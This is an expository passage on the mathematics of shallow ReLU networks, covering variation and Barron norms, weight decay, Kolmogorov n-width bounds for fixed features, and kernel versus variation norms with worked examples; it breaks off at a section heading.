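With a single input, we can compute the norm from the function's graph. As in the importance-sampling example, the unit that switches on at b needs outer weight f″(b). Apart from the weight needed for a linear function that sets the starting height and slope, the total weight is the integral of |f″|. This is the total variation of the slope, or the sum of the sizes of all its rises and falls. Siegel and Xu showed that for ReLU^k the variation space on an interval consists of the functions whose k-th derivative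 has bounded variation.

For a worked example, take the triangular bump max(1 − |x|, 0) on the interval from −2 to 2. It is a network with three units:

max(1 − |x|, 0) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The outer weights have absolute values 1, 2 and 1, which sum to 4. The bump's slope goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 0, and the absolute values of these changes also sum to 4. No other network can represent the bump with a smaller total outer weight, because a normalised unit changes the slope by exactly its outer weight. The variation norm of the bump is therefore 4.

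Sharp or rapidly oscillating functions have large norms, even with one input. Squeezing the bump to a half-width of 0.01 while keeping its height changes the slopes to 100 and −100 and raises the norm to 400. For sin(ωx) on the interval from −1 to 1, the slope's total variation is about 1.27ω² when ω is large.

### Several names for nearly the same norm

E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, started from the parameters of the network. (E is the surname of the mathematician Weinan E.) They wrote a function as an average of a·ReLU(w·x + b) over some probability distribution of the parameters a, w and b, and defined its Barron norm as the smallest possible average of

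|a| (‖w‖_1 + |b|),

where ‖w‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the inner weights. For a finite network the same quantity is the path norm. They named the space after Barron, although the norm is not the one he used in 1993. Other authors use "Barron space" for classes defined by Fourier transforms, so the name alone does not identify the class. Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces*, lists the rival names for the ReLU version: Francis Bach's F_1, Barron space, Radon-BV space, and the variation space of the ReLU dictionary.

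| Norm | Building blocks | Cost of one block |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Barron norm C_f | waves | amplitude × frequency |
| Variation norm | ReLU units with inner weights of length 1 and limited bias | absolute outer weight |
| Bach's F_1 norm | ReLU units with inner weights and bias in a fixed compact set | absolute outer weight |
| Barron norm of E and colleagues | all ReLU units | absolute outer weight × (‖w‖_1 + absolute bias) |
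| Radon-domain norm | all ReLU units; linear functions are free | absolute outer weight × Euclidean length of w |

The last four norms differ mainly in how they treat biases and how they measure the length of w. For example, the three-unit formula for the triangular bump has path norm 1·(1 + 1) + 2·(1 + 0) + 1·(1 + 1) = 6, or 4 if the biases are not counted.

The choice of length matters more as the number of inputs d grows. The unit ReLU((x_1 + … + x_d)/√d) has inner weights of Euclidean length 1, so its variation norm is at most 1. But the absolute values of those weights add up to √d, so its Barron norm is at most √d. On the unit cube it equals √d, because the function takes that value at one corner and no function exceeds its Barron norm there. Li and Lu (2024), in *Function and Derivative Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, showed that for ReLU units on the unit cube, the Barron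 norm is at least a constant times the variation norm and at most a constant times √d times the variation norm.

The same factor of √d appears in the error bounds. In Li and Lu's version, the constant in front of the Barron norm does not depend on d, while the constant in front of the variation norm contains √d because a normalised unit can be that large on the cube. Whether a constant is "independent of dimension" therefore depends on how the norm measures w.

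### Which class contains which

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, put most of these spaces into one framework. They choose an activation σ and an increasing function φ, and penalize each unit by its outer weight times φ(‖w‖_1 + |b|). Complex waves with φ(t) = (1 + t)^s give the spectral Barron space of order s, whose Fourier integral weights each frequency ω by (1 + |ω|)^s. ReLU units with φ(t) = 1 + t give the Barron space of E and colleagues.

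For ReLU units, a faster-growing φ, even an exponential, changes the norm by at most a constant factor, because we can always shrink the inner weights and bias to a moderate size and enlarge the outer weight to compensate. Waves and sigmoids can't be rescaled this way, so for them the choice of φ determines how much a high frequency or a steep slope adds to the norm.

The framework also gives a simple rule for comparing spaces. If every type-A unit can be built from type-B units with a variation norm at most M times its original one, then the same bound holds for every function made of type-A units, because one can replace its units one by one.

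To compare waves with ReLU units, we can write a cosine as a mixture of ReLUs. For z between 0 and Z,

cos z = 1 − ∫ cos(β) ReLU(z − β) dβ,

with β running from 0 to Z. Both sides equal 1 at z = 0, both have slope 0 there, and both have second derivative −cos z. A mirror-image integral handles negative z. Now put z = ω·x. On a ball of radius r, z stays between −r|ω| and r|ω|, so each integral has length r|ω|, and each ReLU(ω·x − β) is |ω| times a normalised unit. Building the wave therefore takes a total outer weight of at most about 2r|ω|². Barron's staircase of step units needed only a multiple of |ω|, because steps reproduce changes in height whereas ReLUs have to reproduce changes in slope.

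A function thus belongs to the ReLU variation space if the Fourier integral defining C_f is still finite when |ω|² replaces |ω|. E and colleagues restate an earlier bound of this kind, ‖f‖ ≤ 2γ(f) + 2‖∇f(0)‖_1 + 2|f(0)|, where γ(f) is the integral of ‖ω‖_1² times the size of the Fourier transform, for the best extension of f beyond the domain. More generally, Lu and Zhang show that the spectral space of order m + 1 lies inside the Barron space for ReLU^m, so under this condition smoother units require a smoother target. For the Gaussian bump with 100 inputs, the integral with |ω|² is 100, compared with about 10 for C_f.

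The inclusion does not hold in reverse. E and Wojtowytsch point to the triangular bump, which three ReLU units compute exactly but which is outside Barron's original class. Its Fourier transform is proportional to (1 − cos ω)/ω², which decays too slowly for the integral with |ω|², or even the one with |ω|, to be finite. Extending the bump differently beyond its domain does not help, because a finite C_f requires a continuous slope and the bump has a corner in the middle.

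There are also functions with a small C_f and an infinite ReLU variation norm. Lu and Zhang use the sum, over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

sin(13^i πx) / (26^i π)

to show that a spectral space of order 1 can contain functions without a second derivative. Multiplying each amplitude by its frequency gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so C_f is exactly 1. The slope of this function is a Weierstrass function, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. A function of bounded variation is differentiable almost everywhere, so the slope has unbounded variation, and the ReLU variation norm is infinite. Barron's original class and the ReLU variation space overlap, but neither contains the other.

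Barron's theorem still applies to this jagged function, even for ReLU networks. E and Wojtowytsch note that the difference ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is a sigmoid, so a network with 2n ReLU units can represent a network of n such sigmoids and reach a squared error of order 1/n. A finite variation norm is therefore sufficient for the 1/n rate but not necessary. However, this construction needs steep sigmoids, which have large weights when built from ReLUs.

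### Bounded weights

E and colleagues proved two theorems that identify their space as the right one for ReLU networks whose weights stay bounded. The direct theorem covers every f in Barron space on the unit cube and every m. Some network f_m with m hidden units satisfies

‖f − f_m‖² ≤ 3‖f‖²_Barron / m,

and its path norm is at most twice the Barron norm of f. The proof samples units at random, as in Maurey's lemma. (The rate itself can be improved because similar units can stand in for one another, and Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, found how far.)

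By the inverse theorem, if a sequence of ReLU networks of any widths has path norms that never exceed Q and converges at every point to a continuous function, then that function is in Barron space and its norm is at most Q. Siegel and Xu prove the analogous result for every dictionary, with convergence in mean square. Their result follows directly from the definition, because the convex hull in their setting includes its limits.

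Together, the two theorems imply that if networks with bounded path norm converge to a target, however slowly, then other networks with bounded path norm converge to it at the rate 1/m. The path norms of any ReLU networks that converge to the jagged function above must grow without limit.

The size of the weights matters because the network has to make predictions on new inputs. If the outer weights are very large while the output is moderate, the output is a small difference between two very large functions, one from the units with positive weights and one from those with negative weights. E and Wojtowytsch warn that these functions can cancel at the training inputs without cancelling elsewhere.

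A bound on the norm limits this danger. E and colleagues measured the risk by the Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best-fitting function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on N inputs. For functions of d variables with Barron norm at most Q, this complexity is at most 2Q√(2 ln(2d)/N). With Q = 1 and 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.065 for 100 variables and 0.11 for a million. The dimension has little effect, provided that Q does not grow with it.

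### The Radon transform and many inputs

With one input, the second derivative of a ReLU unit is a spike at its threshold, and adding up the sizes of the spikes gives the norm. With many inputs, a second derivative of a unit is concentrated on a hyperplane, so taking second derivatives no longer picks out a single unit. In 2020, Greg Ongie and colleagues found a replacement that uses the Radon transform, the mathematical basis of CT scanning. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) explains how it works.

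The Radon transform R takes a function f of d variables and a hyperplane, and returns the integral of f over that hyperplane. We can describe the hyperplane by its perpendicular direction α and its offset t, so the result is a function of α and t. Integrating over a hyperplane blurs the function and weakens high frequencies by a factor of |ω|^(d−1). A filter K, the one that CT scanners use to sharpen their images, multiplies them back up. After this filtering, a ReLU unit vanishes for all directions except its own and the opposite one, and along its own direction it is an ordinary one-variable ReLU in t. Two derivatives in t then turn it into a spike located at the unit's direction and threshold. For a network with outer weights v_k and inner weights w_k, with no two units sharing a crease, the total size of the spikes is

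‖∂_t² K R f‖ = |v_1||w_1| + … + |v_n||w_n|.

The left side also makes sense for functions that are not finite networks, and it defines the Radon-domain norm. Unlike the other definitions, it doesn't require a search over ways to build f. It ignores linear functions, since they have no spikes. Siegel and Xu proved that on a bounded domain it equals the ReLU variation norm, provided we extend f beyond the domain in the way that minimizes the Radon-domain norm and subtract the linear function that makes the variation norm smallest. Restoring the linear part introduces constants that depend on the dimension, and Li and Lu leave the exact growth of these constants as an open problem.

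The formula also shows how much smoothness a finite norm can require. The filter acts like d − 1 derivatives, and the two derivatives in t bring the total to d + 1, or 101 for a function of 100 variables. Wojtowytsch notes that every function with more than d/2 + 1 square-integrable derivatives agrees on any bounded region with a function in Barron space. For 100 inputs, that means more than 51 derivatives. Polynomials already achieve a squared error of order 1/N for functions that smooth, so these functions do not explain an advantage of networks, at least not through the exponent. The variation space is distinctive because it also contains functions with creases, such as a single ReLU unit, provided that the creases lie along suitable directions.

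### Why weight decay penalises this norm

Many people train networks with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training error. For a shallow ReLU network with unpenalised biases, this is equivalent to penalising the variation norm, and it doesn't require computing a Radon transform.

Consider one hidden unit v·ReLU(w·x − b). For any γ > 0, we can multiply w and b by γ and divide v by γ without changing the function:

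(v/γ) ReLU(γw·x − γb) = v ReLU(w·x − b).

The penalty on this unit does change. It becomes

½(v²/γ² + γ²|w|²),

and the half-sum of two squares is never less than the product of the two numbers, which here is |v||w| for every γ. The penalty reaches this minimum when the two squares are equal, at γ = √(|v|/|w|). Suppose, for example, that v = 8 and |w| = 2. The penalty is ½(64 + 4) = 34. With γ = 2, both weights have size 4, the function is the same, and the penalty drops to 16, which is 8 × 2.

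In a network that minimises the training error plus the penalty, the incoming and outgoing weights of every unit must balance, since otherwise rescaling them would lower the penalty. The penalty therefore equals the sum of |v_k||w_k|. If we then rescale every w_k to length 1, this sum becomes the total outer weight. Parhi and Nowak trace an early version of the argument to 1998 and say it became well known only after other researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

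The equivalence explains why weight decay can leave many units with zero weight. In ordinary linear regression, a penalty on squared weights shrinks all of them but rarely makes any exactly zero. The lasso, which penalizes absolute values instead, does produce exact zeros. In a ReLU network, the squared penalty acts like the lasso because each unit's contribution is a product of two weights.

If the penalty includes the biases, the same calculation gives |v| times the length of (w,b), and the corresponding norm is Wojtowytsch's version of the Barron norm. The argument does not work for sigmoids, because rescaling their inner weights changes their shape. For higher powers of the ReLU, the result is different. A ReLU² unit stays the same if w and b are multiplied by γ and v is divided by γ², and minimising the penalty over γ then gives a multiple of (|v||w|²)^(2/3). This favours sparse networks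 even more strongly, but it no longer gives the variation norm.

Parhi and Nowak's representer theorem describes the functions that minimise the training error on N examples plus a multiple of the Radon-domain norm. The minimisation is over all functions with a finite norm, including infinitely wide networks. Under mild conditions on the error measure, at least one minimiser is a shallow ReLU network with fewer than N hidden units plus a linear function. There may be others, but the minimisers form a convex set whose extreme points are all networks of this kind.

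It follows that if training with weight decay reaches a global minimum, a ReLU network with at least N units and an added linear term solves the problem over the whole infinite-dimensional space. Making it wider cannot improve the result. The theorem doesn't guarantee a small network, since with a million examples it allows 999,999 units.

### Where the kinks can lie

A ReLU unit has a crease along a hyperplane, and the crease is equally sharp everywhere on it. A mixture of infinitely many units can have creases in many places, or can smooth them out by spreading the weight over neighbouring units, but it cannot have curved creases. E and Wojtowytsch proved that the points where a function in Barron space is not differentiable form a countable union of flat sets, which can be points, lines, planes and so on, up to hyperplanes.

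More precisely, every such function is a continuously differentiable function plus a countable sum of pieces. Each piece depends only on the projection of x onto some subspace, which may be the whole space, and is continuously differentiable in the projected coordinates except at a single point. Each piece's kink is therefore the same all along the flat set of points that project to that point.

This gives an easy way to show that a function is not in the space. The distance from x to a circle in the plane has a curved crease along the circle, so its norm is infinite. The distance to a single point is in the space, since its only kink is at that point and one can build it by averaging |u·x| over all directions u.

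A function with a finite variation norm also cannot have a crease that ends partway across the domain. This rules out the pyramids used to show that Lipschitz functions suffer from the curse of dimensionality, each of which was placed in a cell that contained no samples. With one input, such a pyramid is a triangular bump with a finite norm, but with two or more inputs its edges end after a short distance, so its norm is infinite. The variation space therefore excludes the functions that argument relied on. Smoothing the pyramid makes its norm finite, but the norm can still be very large.

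Wojtowytsch lists two ways the rigidity of the creases makes the space awkward to work with. If a smooth change of coordinates keeps every function in the space, it must be a linear map plus a shift, because any other map bends some hyperplane. Multiplying a function in the space by a smooth function can also take it out of the space. For example, |x_1| has a crease of constant sharpness along x_1 = 0, but multiplying it by a smooth function of x_2 makes the sharpness vary along the crease.

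A function with an infinite norm can still be easy to approximate. Wojtowytsch studied the equilibrium temperature in a flat plate when the temperature along its edge is a function in Barron space. The temperature inside is generally not in Barron space. If the edge temperature has a kink like that of a ReLU, the slope of the solution grows without limit near the kink, like the logarithm of the distance to it, whereas every function in Barron space has bounded slopes. On a rectangular plate, however, a function with a norm of order log(1/ε) approximates the solution to within ε everywhere. By the direct theorem, the number of hidden units needed for a root-mean-square error of order ε then grows like (log(1/ε))²/ε² instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.001, the extra factor is about 48.

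## Why adjustable features beat fixed ones, and what sparsity has to do with it

Fixed-feature methods, such as polynomial, spline and Fourier approximation, use basis functions chosen before the target is known and fit only the coefficients. A shallow network also fits the functions themselves, since training can change the direction and threshold of every hidden unit. To measure how much this freedom helps on his class of targets, Barron proved a lower bound on the approximation error of every fixed-feature method.

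### What n fixed functions cannot do

Suppose we must pick n functions h_1, …, h_n in advance. When the target f arrives, we may use any linear combination of them, and the error is the root-mean-square distance from f to the nearest combination. The Kolmogorov n-width of a class of targets is the largest such error over the class, for the best possible choice of the n functions:

W_n = inf over h_1, …, h_n of [ sup over f of dist(f, span(h_1, …, h_n)) ].

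This formula fixes the n functions before the target is chosen, so the same n functions must approximate every target in the class. A network's units, however, can depend on the target.

Barron's proof starts with a fact about orthonormal functions e_1, …, e_2n. For any n fixed functions, at least one e_i has a squared error of at least 1/2 when approximated by any linear combination of those n functions.

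To see why, replace the n fixed functions with perpendicular functions g_1, …, g_n of norm 1 that have the same span. The part of e_j that they capture has squared norm

⟨e_j,g_1⟩² + … + ⟨e_j,g_n⟩².

When we sum this over all 2n values of j, each g_i contributes at most ‖g_i‖² = 1, because the squared components of a function along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared norm. The total is therefore at most n, and the average over the 2n functions is at most 1/2. So for at least one e_j, the captured part is at most 1/2, and the rest of e_j is error.

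The same counting argument works for any number N of perpendicular functions. Averaged over these functions, the squared error left by n fixed functions is at least 1 − n/N. If n is one per cent of N, the average squared error is at least 0.99, so the error is large for most of the N functions.

Barron then needed many perpendicular functions with the same moderate norm. The cosines cos(2πk·x) on the unit cube provide them, where k is a list of d nonnegative integers. Cosines with different k are perpendicular, and each has a mean square of 1/2, except the constant function at k = 0. Barron's norm weights each wave by the largest value of |ω·x| on the cube, which is 2π times the total frequency k_1 + … + k_d. Multiplying a cosine of total frequency m by C/(2πm) therefore gives a function of norm C.

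The number of such cosines with total frequency at most m is (m+d)!/(m! d!). If this is at least 2n, the fact about perpendicular functions shows that one of the cosines is at a distance of at least 1/2 from the span of the fixed functions. After rescaling, the distance is still at least C/(4πm). Stirling's formula shows that an m of order d n^(1/d) is large enough, which gives Barron's result:

W_n ≥ κ (C/d) n^(−1/d),

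where κ is a universal constant of at least 0.0047. The squared error of a fixed-feature method therefore cannot fall faster than n^(−2/d) on this class, compared with 1/n for a network. With 100 inputs, halving the lower bound on the root-mean-square error takes 2^100 times as many functions.

If C grows exponentially with d, a network needs exponentially many units, but Barron pointed out that a fixed-feature method may then need superexponentially many functions.

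The factor C/d makes the bound weak when C is small compared with d. With 100 inputs and C = 1, it only rules out squared errors below about 2 × 10^(−9), even for n = 1, which is far below the 0.001 that a user might accept. But much of this weakness comes from the rounding in Stirling's formula, and counting the cosines directly gives a far stronger bound.

### Ninety-six million cosines

With 100 inputs, there are 96,560,646 cosines with a total frequency of at most 5. Half that number of fixed functions, about 48 million, still leaves at least one of the cosines with a squared error of at least 1/4. Since a cosine's mean square is only 1/2, answering zero everywhere would have been just twice as bad. (The tidy formula with κ gives a lower bound of 0.0000015 for the same case.)

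A network can reach a squared error of 1/4 on any one of these cosines with far fewer units. Each cosine has a norm of at most 10π (about 31.4), so Barron's theorem bounds the squared error with n units by (2 × 31.4)²/n, which falls to 1/4 at about 16,000 units. With the smaller constant from Barron's note added in proof, 4,000 units are enough.

Comparing the number of functions slightly overstates the network's advantage, because each adjustable unit here has 102 parameters and each fixed function has one coefficient. But 16,000 units still have only 1.6 million parameters, compared with 48 million coefficients for the fixed functions.

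Even 4,000 units is a large overestimate. Each cosine varies only along the direction k and goes through at most five periods between one corner of the cube and the opposite one. A square wave that jumps between 1/2 and −1/2 wherever the cosine changes sign is never off by more than 1/2, so its squared error is at most 1/4. Ten step units, all facing along k, and a constant are enough to build it. A network with sinusoidal units needs only one unit.

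Approximation with fixed functions was hard because the same functions had to work for all 96 million directions and frequencies. The network has to represent only one of them, but the right one still has to be found.

ReLU networks have a similar advantage on their own variation space. Wojtowytsch cites a bound by Siegel and Xu for functions with a Barron norm of at most 1. On these functions, every linear space of dimension n has a worst-case root-mean-square error of at least order n^(−3/(2d)), whereas shallow networks reach n^(−1/2−3/(2d)). The exponents differ by 1/2 in every dimension. With 100 inputs, the fixed-feature exponent is 0.015, and halving an error that falls at this rate takes about 10^20 times as many functions, compared with about 3.8 times as many units at the network's rate.

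### Why a few chosen terms are enough

Choosing the units after seeing the target would not help if every target needed nearly all of them. Parhi and Nowak attribute the dimension-free rate to sparsity, meaning that a few terms account for most of the function. Whether a class of functions has this property depends on how one measures coefficient size.

Their example of a problem that suffers from the curse of dimensionality is reconstructing a band-limited signal, which contains no frequencies above some cutoff. Shannon's sampling theorem says that samples on a fine enough regular grid determine such a signal exactly. The samples are also its coefficients in a basis of shifted sinc functions, and the sum of their squares is the signal's energy. With d inputs, the grid has exponentially many points, and a bound on the energy does not reduce the number of samples needed, because the energy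 could be concentrated anywhere on the grid or spread evenly over all of it.

Now bound the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead. Let f be a combination of perpendicular functions of norm 1, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most V. Keep the n terms with the largest coefficients and drop the rest. Let t be the size of the largest coefficient we dropped. The n coefficients we kept are all at least t, so they use up at least nt of the total V, and the dropped ones add up to at most V − nt. None of the dropped coefficients is larger than t, so their squares add up to at most

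t(V − nt) ≤ V²/(4n).

The sum of these squares is the squared error. It falls like 1/n, and neither the number of inputs nor the number of available functions appears in it.

A bound on the sum of squares gives no comparable guarantee. If all 96,560,646 cosines, rescaled to norm 1, have the same coefficient of about 0.0001, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, but the best thousand terms capture only about 0.001 per cent of the function's squared norm. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to about 9,800, so a bound on that sum would either exclude the function or require a very large V.

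A small sum of absolute values is also not enough by itself. A single cosine with coefficient 1 has a sum of only 1, yet fixed functions fail on single cosines. The table gives the worst squared error when the target is a combination of these 96,560,646 functions and a method may use 1,000 terms.

| | 1,000 functions fixed in advance | 1,000 terms chosen for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of coefficients add up to at most 1 | 1 | 0.99999 |
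| Absolute values add up to at most 1 | at least 0.99999 | 0.00025 |

Only the combination of a sparse target and a free choice of terms gives a small error.

Hidden units are not perpendicular, so we can't just compute all the coefficients and keep the largest. A target might use a million nearly identical units, each with a tiny weight, when one unit with the combined weight would be enough. Maurey's lemma and Jones's greedy method both handle this case, with the variation norm in place of V. Parhi and Nowak call this result the Maurey–Jones–Barron lemma.

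A function with a small variation norm is "sparse" in the sense that a few well-chosen units can approximate it closely. The word is slightly misleading, since representing the function exactly may take infinitely many units.

Signal processing researchers had already exploited the same property with wavelets, which are short ripples at different positions and scales. In a typical photograph, most wavelet coefficients are near zero and the large ones sit along edges, so keeping only the few large ones preserves the picture. Compressed sensing recovers a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has coefficients. It does this by finding the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values that fit the measurements. Training a shallow ReLU network with weight decay has a similar objective, because weight decay penalises the variation norm.

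The analogy with wavelets fails when we search for the best features. The elements of an orthonormal wavelet basis can be listed, and a fast algorithm computes every coefficient. Hidden units form a continuum in d + 1 dimensions, and the best ones could be anywhere in it.

### Two norms on the same hidden units

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, compared sums of absolute values with sums of squares for hidden units. Choose a probability distribution τ over the units, for instance one that favours no direction, and write the target as

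f(x) = ∫ p(v) φ_v(x) dτ(v),

where φ_v is the unit with inner weights and bias v, and p(v) is its outer weight. The variation norm is the smallest possible value of ∫|p(v)| dτ(v), allowing for limits in which p concentrates on single units. Bach's other norm is the smallest possible square root of ∫p(v)² dτ(v). We can call it the kernel norm, because the functions for which it is finite form the space in which a kernel method works, with the kernel

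k(x,y) = ∫ φ_v(x) φ_v(y) dτ(v).

This kernel measures how similarly the units respond to two inputs x and y. The average of |p| never exceeds its root mean square, so the kernel norm is at least as large as the variation norm, and every function in the kernel space is also in the variation space.

The reverse fails even for a single hidden unit, which has a variation norm of at most 1 but is generally not in the kernel space. We can approximate it with units close to it, which make up a share δ of all units. To give them a total weight of 1, we set p to 1/δ on this share and 0 elsewhere. The integral of |p| is then 1 however small δ is, but the integral of p² is 1/δ, which grows without limit as the approximation improves.

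In high dimensions, δ is tiny even for a rough imitation. With 100 inputs, fewer than one direction in 10^30 lies within 30 degrees of a given direction. Spreading the weight over those directions would give a kernel norm above 10^15.

The two norms also lead to different kinds of predictors. Given M training examples, minimising the error under a limit on either norm produces a function with at most M terms. With the kernel norm, the terms are k(x,x_1), …, k(x,x_M), which we know as soon as we have the inputs x_1, …, x_M. With the variation norm, the terms are hidden units, and Bach stresses that we don't know in advance which ones.

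A kernel method is thus a fixed-feature method, provided that the choice of kernel does not depend on the target. Its M functions are fixed before any labels are used, so Barron's counting argument applies. Given a million examples of one of the 96,560,646 cosines, any such method has a squared error of at least about 0.495, averaged over the possible cosines, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. The examples contain enough information to do much better, because testing every cosine against a handful of noise-free examples could identify the right one, but a kernel method does not perform this search.

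### Targets that depend on a few directions

Suppose f depends on its 100 inputs only through one weighted sum, so that f(x) = g(w·x). We can build f from hidden units whose weight vectors all point along w or −w. Its variation norm is then no larger than that of g as a function of one variable, regardless of d. The same argument works for a function of s weighted sums, because the weight vectors only need to lie in an s-dimensional subspace.

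The kernel norm can't benefit in this way, since it becomes infinite when all the weight sits on a vanishing share of the units. Bach quantified the difference for functions on a sphere. With ReLU units, g needs about two bounded derivatives to have a finite variation norm. When d = 100, 52 bounded derivatives are enough for a finite kernel norm, but some functions of a single direction with 51 derivatives have an infinite kernel norm. The kernel method treats such a function much like any other function of 100 variables.

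Bach used this difference to bound the excess risk after training on M examples. The excess risk is the expected loss on new data minus that of the best predictor of the given form. The table shows the bounds for ReLU units and bounded inputs, without logarithmic factors. The functions in the table are Lipschitz but otherwise arbitrary.

| Form of the target | Variation norm | Kernel norm |
|---|---|---|
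| Any Lipschitz function of d inputs | M^(−1/(d+3)) | M^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Linear function | d^(1/2) M^(−1/2) | d M^(−1/2) |
| Network of k ReLU units | k d^(1/2) M^(−1/2) | M^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Sum of k functions of one direction each | k d^(1/2) M^(−1/4) | M^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Function of s directions | d^(1/2) M^(−1/(s+3)) | M^(−1/(d+3)) |

We don't need to know which row applies, because the same method achieves all the bounds in the middle column with a suitable limit on the variation norm. Bach calls this adaptivity.

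The exponent 1/(s+3) comes from balancing approximation error against overfitting. A Lipschitz function with a kink or a rough patch may have an infinite variation norm, so we approximate it with a function of norm at most δ. If the function depends on s directions, the approximation error is of order δ^(−2/(s+1)). Increasing δ reduces this error but allows more overfitting, which adds an error of order δ/√M. The two are equal when δ = M^((s+1)/(2(s+3))), and both are then of order M^(−1/(s+3)). The full dimension d affects the overfitting term only through the size of the inputs, which produces the factor d^(1/2).

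For a target that depends on two of 100 dimensions, the bound scales with the number of examples n as n^(-1/5) with the variation norm and n^(-1/103) with the kernel norm. Halving it therefore takes 32 times as many examples with the variation norm and about 10^31 times as many with the kernel norm.

Bach's method can work even when there are more input variables than examples. If we measure inner weights by the sum of their absolute values, and the target depends on only q of the d variables, the factor d^(1/2) in the last row becomes √q (log d)^(1/(q+3)). With q = 2, increasing d from 100 to a million raises the bound by about 25 per cent.

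All the entries in the table are upper bounds, so the right-hand column needs some caution. Bach found no better bound for the kernel norm but did not prove matching lower bounds, so the table alone does not show that kernel methods must do this badly. The evidence for that comes from n-widths and from the functions missing from the kernel space.

The first row also shows that adjustable units don't help when the target has no such structure. Bach shows that a ReLU network with n units can approximate any Lipschitz function with a maximum error of order n^(−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor, and cites an older result that this order cannot be improved. All the variation-norm bounds also assume that the learner finds the best units, and Bach knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for doing so.

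### Random features and a single ReLU

A random-feature method draws the inner weights of a network at random, freezes them, and fits only the outer weights. This approximates a kernel method with little computation. With m random units, the average of φ_v(x)φ_v(y) over the draws approaches the kernel k(x,y) as m grows. The features are still fixed, because the draw does not depend on the target, so for any draw of fewer than 48 million units, the average squared error over the 96 million cosines is above 1/4.

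Cosines may be an unfair test for ReLU units, so in 2019 Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir took a single ReLU as the target, with normally distributed inputs. They proved that for some choice of its weights and bias, random features cannot approximate it well unless the number of features or the size of their coefficients is exponential in d. A network with adjustable units can represent it exactly with one unit. They meant the result as a challenge to theories that explain the success of neural networks by assuming that training barely moves the inner weights, which makes the network behave like a random-feature method.

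"For some choice of its weights and bias" is an important restriction. Take ReLU(w·x) with no bias, a weight vector of length 1, and 100 independent standard normal inputs. Its mean square is 0.5. The best combination of the 5,151 polynomials of degree at most 2, which are fixed features, has a squared error of only 0.011. These fixed features are therefore adequate if an error of about two per cent of the mean square is acceptable. Reducing the error to 0.005 requires polynomials up to degree 4, of which there are 4,598,126. The advantage of adjustable units is therefore small at low accuracy, but very large when the kink must be reproduced or when large weights and biases make the unit's shape hard to approximate with low-degree polynomials.

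In a 2020 paper on the decay of Kolmogorov widths, E and Wojtowytsch showed more generally that kernel spaces approximate functions in Barron space poorly in mean square when the dimension d is high. For some of these functions, the approximation's kernel norm has to grow like a power of 1/ε to bring the error down to ε, and the exponent grows in proportion to d.

### Where fixed features do just as well

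Kernel methods have dimension-free rates too. Suppose that f has a finite kernel norm, so that f(x) = ∫ p(v) φ_v(x) dτ(v) with a finite integral of p². Draw m units v_1, …, v_m from τ, without looking at the target, and use

f_m(x) = (p(v_1) φ_(v_1)(x) + … + p(v_m) φ_(v_m)(x))/m.

The expected value of each term is f(x), so the errors cancel as in Maurey's lemma. If every unit has norm at most b, the expected squared error is at most b²/m times the integral of p². With the best p, this bound equals b² times the squared kernel norm, divided by m. The dimension does not appear in the bound. Only the outer weights p(v_i) depend on the target.

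Bach notes that even the sharper exponents are the same for the two norms. Reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2d/(d+3)) ReLU units, whether the target has kernel norm 1 or variation norm 1.

Networks without adjustable units can therefore also achieve a dimension-free rate, but they differ from networks with adjustable units in which functions have a moderate norm. We can show this for the cosines by combining the sampling bound with Barron's counting argument. Suppose every unit is at most 1 in size. If all 96,560,646 cosines had a kernel norm below 3,400, then 48 million random units would approximate them better on average than any 48 million fixed functions can. So at least one cosine has a kernel norm of at least 3,400, whatever distribution τ we choose. In contrast, we can build every cosine in the list from step units with a total outer weight of at most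 20, because each cosine rises and falls by at most 20 in total over its five periods.

For very smooth targets, fixed units can match the network's exponent. In 2025, Liu, Mao and Xu proved a theorem on what they call linearised networks, which Mao and Xu restate. Spread the inner weights and biases of N ReLU^k units evenly over a sphere, keep them there, and fit only the outer weights. If the target has Sobolev smoothness (d + 2k + 1)/2, the root-mean-square error is of order

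N^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)),

which is the exponent that shallow networks with adjustable units achieve on the variation space. Fitting the outer weights is an ordinary least-squares problem with no local optima.

Linearised networks also make better use of smoothness than some classical methods. Piecewise linear finite elements cannot beat an error of order N^(−2/d) on typical smooth functions, however many derivatives they have, so with 100 inputs their exponent is at most 0.02. Fixed ReLU units also produce piecewise linear functions, but their creases run across the whole domain in many directions. This lets them reach an exponent of 0.515, also with 100 inputs, for a target with smoothness 51.5.

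This result does not depend on sparsity. The theorem allows outer weights whose squares add up to a constant divided by N, so each weight can be of order 1/N and all the units can contribute about equally. A very smooth function can be built from units oriented in every direction, and the exact choice of units matters little.

The exponent in this theorem is the classical ratio of smoothness to dimension, which supports Mao and Xu's view that the class of targets matters more than the architecture. But the theorem does not cover functions with kinks, such as a single ReLU, where adjustable units still have an advantage.

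The constant in the theorem also depends on d and k, which the exponent does not show. With 100 inputs, it takes more than 10^30 fixed units to have one within 30 degrees of every direction. In high dimension, any practical number of evenly spread units therefore leaves almost all directions far from the nearest unit.

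## How fast the error can fall, and what the count looks like in bits

Maurey's lemma guarantees an error of order n^(−1/2), and no larger exponent is possible for dictionaries in general. But hidden units with similar weights can partly stand in for one another. Between 1996 and 2022, several groups used this to raise the exponent above 1/2 and finally found its exact value. (Errors in this section are root-mean-square errors unless stated otherwise.)

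### Grouping similar units

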